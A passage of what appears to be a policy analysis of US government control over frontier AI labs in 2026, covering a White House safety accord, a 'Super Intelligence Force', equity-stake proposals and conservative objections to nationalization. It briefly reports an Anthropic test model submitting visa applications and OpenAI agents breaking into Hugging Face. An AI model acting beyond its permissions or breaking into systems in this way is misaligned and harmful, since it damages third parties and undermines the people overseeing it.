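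Lutnick's argument is reasonable for a company that has accepted a subsidy, but it is harder to apply to the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic raised their money from private investors, so the government has no large grant to convert into shares. Buying 5% of Anthropic at its November valuation would cost about $75 billion, and Congress would have to provide the money. A lab could instead give the government shares, presumably hoping for goodwill, permits or contracts in return. The gift's value to the lab would depend on how much officials could help or harm it.

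Bernie Sanders named a specific legal instrument, a 50% tax payable in shares, which would need an act of Congress. If the tax gave the government half of each company's shares with voting rights, officials could largely choose the directors and, through them, decide what the company trains and whom it serves. His proposal would therefore come close to hard nationalization, whereas the Intel model would leave those decisions to the managers.

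The meeting that was supposed to follow Trump's remarks seems to have produced no deal. Neither the White House nor any frontier lab had announced a federal stake by early December. When the executives came to the White House in late September, they signed an agreement on safety controls.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed that agreement on 29 September with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check them, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These steps have no legal force for now, though the accord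 says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Trump called the accord "morally binding".

The signatures might still matter legally. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and it could have a case against a lab that advertised its audits and then skipped them. But such a case would punish the lab for a false claim to customers, without letting officials stop a dangerous training run.

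Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it with Emil Michael, the trade commission's chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

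The force will not be a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains, even though its name suggests a programme to build superintelligence and its members are senior enough for one. It has 120 days from 15 October, when it adopted its charter, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, so the report is due in mid-February 2027.

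In a television interview on 30 September, Clayton rejected a pause because other countries would carry on, and said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared the task to the early days of aviation, when the government promoted flying and safety together. The comparison is awkward for someone defending voluntary promises, because federal law has required pilots and aircraft to have licences or certificates since 1926.

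At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use dangers, and on keeping models under control. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But its leaders told the companies that late warnings and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael, who celebrated Anthropic's defeat in court, is now designing a system for Anthropic and other labs to report break-ins, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its limits) and similar problems to him.

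On 3 December members of the force met the six companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process to keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its controls and will "aim" to have had a board committee review its compliance.

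The deadlines are an improvement on September's promises, because an outsider can at least see whether a company has hired an auditor. But as described, each company still writes its own standards, hires its own auditor and reports to its own directors. Banks and listed companies also pay their auditors, but regulators set the rules those auditors apply and can punish them for a bad audit. Until someone does the same for AI, the accord is weaker than the security conditions in the earlier range, under which officials can delay or forbid a release.

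### What a Democratic Congress changes

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, so they will control its committees and their subpoenas from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects them to examine how the Pentagon uses AI and how its relationships with the labs have influenced its purchasing. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Companies can ignore such a request more safely than a subpoena.

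The Democrats' proposals would restrict AI companies more than the accord does. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before a model's release and mandatory incident reporting. Other Democrats favour making developers liable for harm, or giving AI companies federal charters like those of banks. A charter could be the strongest of these measures, since a government that grants permission to operate can usually attach conditions to it and revoke it.

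Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong legislation is now much more likely. It is still far from becoming law. WilmerHale's count, with a few races undecided, gave Democrats 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. They would need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster on most bills, and 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. Their best chance may be to attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump cannot easily veto.

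The new majority also makes some kinds of presidential control harder. Warren is widely expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to HeadTopics' *Blue wave puts AI companies in the regulatory crosshairs*. That committee handles the Defense Production Act, so a president who wanted to use the act to deprive private training runs of resources would have to deal with Warren, who called the February threat extortion. A national project would also need funding from the same Congress. The government may therefore gain more power over the labs through legislation, while Trump finds it harder to control them alone.

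### Was this the predicted takeover?

| Step in 2026 | Legal instrument | Outcome by early December | Place on the range of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel Anthropic, 24 February | Defense Production Act | Dropped within days | Priority orders or stronger, but never used |
| Exclusion of Claude, 3 March | Two laws on supply-chain risk | Upheld under one and unlawful under the other | Purchasing, at its harshest |
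| Talk of public shares, 5 June | None chosen | No stake in a frontier lab announced | Equity stake, proposed only |
| White House accord, 29 September | None | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January | Weaker than security conditions |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | A charter with no new rules | Report due in mid-February | Coordination, with no control over ownership |

Little of this resembles the merged national project that Aschenbrenner predicted for 2027 or 2028. The companies still hold their models' weights, choose what to train, and sell to the public. He was right that officials would become much more alarmed around 2026, and he would probably say that the takeover comes after the alarm. But the administration responded by asking the companies to police themselves, which fits poorly with his claim that no state would leave such a technology in private hands.

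Karp expected a lab that defied the military to lose its independence, but Anthropic defied it and stayed independent. The government punished the company by changing supplier. Because OpenAI was willing to do the work, the Pentagon had no need to seize anything. If one lab had been far ahead of the rest, officials could not have replaced it so easily, and Hegseth's other threat would have looked more attractive.

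Events in 2026 best fit the forecast that government control would come in small steps, though one year is too short to tell whether those steps will add up. Most of them were voluntary. The D.C. Circuit's ruling is the clearest exception, and if it survives, later defense secretaries of either party will be able to use it against any lab whose model refuses an order.

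## Why do other conservatives warn against nationalization?

Most of the conservative warnings against nationalizing AI date from 2026, when Trump talked about public shares in the labs and the Pentagon fought Anthropic. Nobody in the administration had proposed merging the labs into a project to build AGI, so the critics mainly attacked equity stakes and pressure on suppliers. Some of their arguments apply even more strongly to a national project, but those that depend on the details of share ownership hardly apply.

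### Can officials pick the right lab?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the fullest economic case against nationalization in June 2026. He sees markets as a way of finding out which AI model designs will work and what customers will pay for. Nobody knows either in advance, so companies try different answers, and those that guess badly lose their investors' money. If the government owned the labs, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support, and politics would influence their choices.

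This argument is strong for AGI, because specialists don't agree on which problems remain, so an official would have little basis for making decisions. It is weaker for tasks like guarding a data centre, where people already know roughly what to do.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument in March 2026, in reply to Aschenbrenner. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb but points out that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has far more say in the economy. That is good evidence against moving the work into a government laboratory, but weaker evidence against a directed consortium, in which the same companies would do the work under a federal programme director.

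Republican senators have a more practical worry. Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that he did not want the government "tied in equity-wise with one company" when a better one might come along. Suppose the government owns 5% of Larkspur, the hypothetical lab, a stake worth $20 billion. The Pentagon then tests a rival's model and finds it better. If giving the rival the contract would cut Larkspur's share price by 10%, the government would lose $2 billion on paper by buying the better product. An honest official might still choose the rival, but the rival would have reason to doubt that and might not bid.

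In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object that the government would regulate AI companies while owning part of them, so competitors could not tell whether a ruling followed the rules or protected the government's investment. They expect start-ups to respond by hiring lobbyists. They also compare choosing AI's permanent winners now to choosing the internet giants of 2026 in 1996, two years before Google was founded.

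These conservatives cite the rescue of the car industry in 2008 and 2009 as a precedent. The Treasury became General Motors' controlling shareholder and took a direct stake in Chrysler, and politicians then lobbied both companies over which dealerships and factories to close. The government meant to sell those shares as soon as it could, but the proposals for AI set no end date for the government's role.

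Officials have sometimes welcomed the conflict of interest. Ely Sandler notes in *State Capitalism in America* that the federal departments buying stakes in 2025 promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments. That may please taxpayers, but it gives competing companies reason to fear that the government will favor the firms it partly owns.

In November 2026 a coalition opposed a plan to let the Pentagon acquire such stakes under the annual defence bill. Its letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes*, also argues that the stakes would complicate Congress's yearly decision about whether a programme still deserves money. Once the Pentagon owned part of a supplier, lawmakers would have to work out how much of the Pentagon's budget request meets a military need and how much protects an earlier investment. The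 signatories included the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute and the progressive group Demand Progress, so the objection is not limited to the right.

Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* describes two administration designs that might answer part of the criticism. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred to put any shares in a type of sovereign wealth fund, a pool of investments that a government holds for the public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to seed Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

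A fund that held the same percentage of every leading lab would have no reason to favor one, which answers Rounds's objection. It would still lose money if a newcomer or a free model took customers from all of them, so the government would have an interest in protecting the established labs as a group. Bessent's design is better on this point because families would own the shares. It also resembles Huddleston and DeHaven's answer to concentrated AI wealth, which is to let more people own some of it privately.

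Neither design settles how the government would get the shares. If Larkspur "voluntarily" gives the government 5% of its shares while waiting for a permit from the same administration, the gift looks like payment for the permit, no matter who receives the dividends.

Some opponents of public stakes have a financial interest in the outcome. *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*, by NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, calls the idea un-American and attributes the industry's success to light regulation. NetChoice's members would benefit from light regulation whether or not that explanation is correct.

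### Speech, privacy and property

David Sacks gave the best-known warning on 5 June 2026. He had been Trump's AI czar and still chaired the president's council of science advisers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks slams Sanders AI plan, warns of CCP-style social credit*. Bernie Sanders had just proposed public ownership of half of the largest AI companies, and Sacks replied on X that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress.

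Sacks appealed to many conservatives' fear that officials could use a central bank digital currency, which is electronic money issued by the state, to watch or block people's payments. He said they should worry more about "central government AI", which he described as "a system with even more totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) quotes part of the post, in which he predicted that such a system would "curate reality", rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. America would then have beaten China but copied its methods of social control.

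A 5% stake with no votes would not by itself let anyone rewrite history. Thierer tries to show how government ownership could lead to that, using the government's golden share in US Steel. The administration has already used that share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and he thinks officials with similar influence over an AI company could press it about what its models tell people. The comparison works if the government's shares carry a veto, as they do in US Steel, but less well for a minority stake like the one in Intel.

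Thierer's other example weakens the link to ownership. He points out that Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over news coverage and late-night comedy that he disliked. Carr needed no shares in the broadcasters to do this, so a determined official can put pressure on speech through regulation alone. Ownership would only give him another way to do it. Conservatives who take the danger seriously should worry about licensing AI companies at least as much as about buying shares in them.

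The danger would be much greater in a national project that controlled the only advanced model. Greg Lukianoff, who heads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech organisation, warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could distort "the production of knowledge itself", according to Thierer. If several companies sell models, a user who suspects one is slanted can ask another.

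Sacks also blamed the labs for their own trouble. He said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had damaged public trust by predicting huge job losses, and that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". He has also accused labs of inviting seizure by comparing their products to nuclear weapons. Palantir's Alex Karp made much the same complaint that week. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Karp had spent six months telling other technology leaders "we're going to be nationalized", and that he wanted them to stop attributing layoffs to AI when they had other causes.

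Sacks's advice is politically sound, since few voters will accept that a company should own something its chief executive likens to a bomb. But his criticism of the labs holds only if the comparison exaggerates the danger. If a model could help a novice make a pathogen, a lab that kept quiet would avoid seizure by hiding a danger the government ought to know about. The advice makes sense only if, as Sacks believes, the labs oversell the risks.

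### What Dean Ball defended

Dean Ball warns about government compulsion. He was the main staff author of the 2025 AI Action Plan for the administration he criticised, and is now a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. In *Clawed*, published in Hyperdimensional, he treats the Pentagon's action against Anthropic as an attack on private property and free speech.

Ball concedes that the Pentagon "has a point", because it sounds wrong for a private company to limit what the military may do. But he points out that suppliers do this all the time, with contracts that forbid the use of a communications system in certain countries or certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. Those limits are mostly technical or commercial, while Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was closer to a policy. Ball thinks the military probably should not accept such terms, though two administrations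 had accepted Anthropic's.

Ball thinks the Pentagon should have canceled the contract and explained why. It could also have written a standard clause for classified AI purchases that barred contractors from imposing policy limits or accepting them from their own suppliers. Instead, Hegseth threatened Anthropic's business with every company that sells to the military. Ball understood the message as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". He asks readers to imagine the military demanding Google's search records from around the world and threatening to blacklist the company if it refused. Even if the government paid for the records, Google would have lost the right to say no, which Ball considers a large part of ownership.

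The formal decision that followed was narrower, and its practical effect was close to Ball's own remedy, but he still thought it could do harm. On the economics podcast EconTalk (2026), he asked whether Microsoft would have become the company it is if the Pentagon had barred its contractors from using Windows on defence work in the early 1990s.

Ball also worried about sales abroad. When he worked for the White House, he told foreign officials who called America unreliable to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, which was steadier than the government. That answer stops working if customers come to see American companies as arms of the state, as many already see Chinese ones. He predicted that the political risk would make it more expensive for the whole industry to raise money. Anthropic's record share sale that November suggests that investors were not very worried, although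 a court had by then ruled partly in the company's favour. Ball had allowed for this, writing that if AI improves fast enough, customers may accept the risk because they cannot do without the best models.

Emil Michael of the Pentagon gave the hawks' reply in a television interview quoted in Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. He said the military had come to rely on a single supplier that wanted to impose its own policy views during operations. Americans can vote out a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic, so a conservative can reasonably think that decisions about war belong to the president. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not justify punishing the first one. Ball's clause would have dealt with the dependence Michael described.

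Michael does not support nationalization either. In September 2026, when an interviewer asked whether the government should take stakes in AI companies, he said "I hope not", according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He evidently thinks the government can control what it buys without interfering with the owners. Ball objects that an owner who cannot refuse the government's terms has already lost something important.

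An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, calls on developers to build respect for human liberty into AI models, so that a model would resist an order to spy on the public, whoever gave it. The approach comes from privacy activists who designed encryption so that even a hostile government could not read people's messages. The article quotes Edward Snowden, who leaked details of American surveillance programmes in 2013, as telling engineers to design systems without a "head that the state can point a gun at".

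The D.C. Circuit's September ruling made Reason's advice harder to follow, because the majority counted Claude's built-in limits against Anthropic. A lab that followed the advice could better protect its customers from surveillance but lose its defence contracts as a result. A model with published weights would have no company behind it for the government to threaten, but nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to help terrorists.

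### Socialism under any president

Some Republicans object to public ownership on principle, largely regardless of whether it would work. When Trump took the Intel stake in August 2025, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky asked whether it was "a step toward socialism", reasoning that socialism means the government owning the means of production. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said he could not see how the purchase fitted with "true conservatism and true free-market capitalism". Crooks and Liars, a left-wing blog, quoted both remarks in June 2026, when the argument turned to AI.

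Other Republican senators were also unenthusiastic about government stakes in AI companies. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said he did not want the government involved in the private sector (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the proposal a "head-scratcher", Semafor reported. John Kennedy of Louisiana was concerned about the companies' leaders, whom he said he trusted "like I trust the rest-stop bathroom".

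Paul's definition is simple, but it doesn't measure control very well. It covers the Intel stake, which brings little control, and misses the golden share in US Steel, which brings a veto but no direct financial stake. Partly for this reason, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute prefers the term "state corporatism" to "socialism" in *Year America Went Kinda Socialist*. He uses it to mean a close relationship between the government and particular companies. In *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump's State Corporatism* (2026), he finds it spreading from steel and chips into defence and mining. His term suits the AI disputes better, since most of the pressure on the labs came through contracts and threats, with no change of ownership.

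Conservatives who object on principle also make a prediction about what the next president will do. Chapman (2025), in *Will Trump’s “State Capitalism … a Hybrid Between Socialism and Capitalism*, quotes a warning from The Wall Street Journal that Republicans will no longer be able to object to state ownership. If chips and steel matter too much to leave to the market, lawmakers can say the same of food and medicine. Chapman recalls the economist Ludwig von Mises's phrase "socialism by installments".

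The record partly supports this. Cato counted federal holdings in roughly 20 companies in early June 2026, Lichtenberg reported, and in 41 by the end of the year. Sanders proposed his AI fund less than ten months after the Intel deal. But he did not get the idea from Trump, because in 2022, when Joe Biden was president, he had already wanted the government to take shares in subsidised chipmakers. Trump's Intel deal did make it harder for Republicans to argue that government ownership of part of OpenAI would be un-American.

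The John Birch Society has campaigned against communism and federal power since the 1950s. In November 2026, its magazine, The New American, was still objecting that government stakes in AI would concentrate even more power in Washington, even though a Republican president was considering them (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*).

Vice President JD Vance gave the best reply from the right when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that if all the wealth from AI goes to one group of people, "you're going to have communism", according to Huddleston and DeHaven. He presumably means that voters who get nothing from AI will eventually elect someone who seizes all that wealth. Trump made the point in a friendlier way, saying that people would like AI better if they shared in its success. On this view, giving the public a small stake in AI would protect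 private property in the long run.

Huddleston and DeHaven answer that state ownership is an odd protection against communism. That is a good debating point, but it does not refute Vance's prediction. If AI does take over much paid work, defenders of free markets will need some way to spread the gains. Thierer suggests taxes on all industries, which would raise money without making officials shareholders, though many conservatives who object to public ownership would object to those taxes too.

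The principle against nationalization also has to allow an exception for defence. The government owned the plants that made plutonium in 1945, and few conservatives think it should have let DuPont sell nuclear weapons. A critic who accepts this exception has to argue about whether it covers AGI, and calling nationalization "socialism" does not help answer that question.

### The populist objection to both sides

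Senator Josh Hawley distrusts the companies as much as he distrusts the government that might buy them. In *Debatable* he called "big government" and "Big Tech" the "two worst actors in America, or pretty close", and said he didn't want to combine them. He would rather break up the large companies and give people more control over their data.

Hawley agrees with the market critics that the government should not own the labs, but with almost nothing else they recommend, because they want Washington to leave the labs alone. His plan also conflicts with a national project, which would merge the labs, because he wants more of them, each with less power.

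Hawley was "a little bit warmer" to a sovereign wealth fund. Whether that is consistent with opposing nationalization depends on what the fund would hold. Under Sanders's bill, it would hold half of each large AI company, with votes and board seats, which would amount to big government owning Big Tech. Alaska offers a more conservative model. Since 1976, the state has put part of its oil income into a fund that invests widely and pays residents a yearly dividend, but it does not run the oil companies. A national fund financed by a tax on AI profits and holding ordinary investments could share the money without combining big government and Big Tech, which Hawley considers the two worst actors.

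Other populists see public stakes as a favour to the companies. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, argued in June 2026 that OpenAI was offering shares in a loss-making business that needs enormous capital. Lichtenberg made a similar point in Fortune, reporting that OpenAI's documents projected losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029.

The government spends nothing when a lab gives its shares away, but the gift could make a later bailout more likely. If Larkspur ran out of money while millions of children's accounts held its shares, a president would find it much harder to let the lab fail. The bailout charge also fits some labs better than others, since Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic was heading for its first profitable quarter.

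The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* appeared in September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It goes beyond the question of who profits, and argues that because conservatives want to preserve their institutions and way of life, they should be wary of a technology that promises to change both so quickly. It calls for humility and criticises the White House for using competition with China to dismiss every doubt. It also questions the labs' motives, noting that a company preparing to sell shares may have its own reasons for saying how powerful its product is.

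This objection applies more directly to a Manhattan Project for AGI than the others do. Thierer and Sacks want America to build the most capable AI but disagree with the project's supporters about who should build it. A conservative who fears the change itself would still fear it if the government were in charge.

But restraint also requires government power. If companies will not slow down by themselves, government inspectors must be able to halt a training run. Populists distrust the federal establishment that would employ those inspectors. The article calls for a political response without specifying one. It notes that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders had just headlined the same "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, and it predicts that Republicans will settle into uncritical enthusiasm by 2028 unless conservatives win the argument first.

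### If AGI is near, is there an alternative?

Ball believes that AI is improving rapidly and may become the most powerful technology anyone has made, so he can't reject a national project on the grounds that AGI is decades away, as some conservatives can. For people who share his view, security is the hardest part of Aschenbrenner's case to answer. Spies may steal the models, customers may misuse them, and a company may end up with more power than the state.

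Theft is the easiest problem for the critics to address. Thierer accepts rules that apply to everyone, and Congress could require any company training a very large model to vet its staff, guard the weights and admit inspectors. It could do this without favoring particular companies or transferring any shares. Such a rule would also avoid concentrating the whole American effort in one project that a rival might sabotage. But several critics want less than this. Huddleston and DeHaven recommend voluntary frameworks, which a lab under pressure from competitors could abandon when security became expensive.

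Huddleston and DeHaven also want Congress to limit how officials use export controls. In June 2026 the administration suddenly imposed them on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access to both for all users. Huddleston and DeHaven cite this as proof that political decisions make AI unreliable for the businesses that depend on it. A hawk could cite the same episode to show that the government can restrict foreign access to a dangerous model without owning any of the company. Both readings are fair, and they suggest that Congress should keep the power but require more notice and narrower orders.

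Misuse is a harder problem for free-market conservatives. Michael would let companies release products and have the government enforce existing law when something goes wrong. He doubted that any regulation would have prevented the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Punishing a company afterwards works well when it can pay for the harm. But if Larkspur is worth $100 billion and its model causes $2 trillion of damage, Larkspur can pay at most a twentieth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough. For harms on that scale, somebody has to test the model before release and be able to refuse permission. This is a security condition in the range of control described at the start. It falls well short of government ownership, but free-market conservatives have mostly resisted it.

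The critics' answer is weakest on how to limit the power of a private lab. Competition would restrain each lab as long as several had similar capabilities, as the leading ones have so far, and Hawley's proposed break-ups might help preserve that balance. But competition would fail if one lab's systems began improving themselves and left the others behind. A national project would not remove the problem either, since it would give the same power to the White House.

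Ball answers that people should not assume "democratic" control means government control, and that the law should limit what the government itself may do with AI. He thinks those limits will matter more than almost anything else for American liberty. He does not say who would restrain a company that had gained a decisive lead. His safeguard also depends on Congress, and in the same essay he wrote that the idea of passing a law had become "increasingly a joke". If AI advances as fast as he expects, lawmakers would have to act within a few years.
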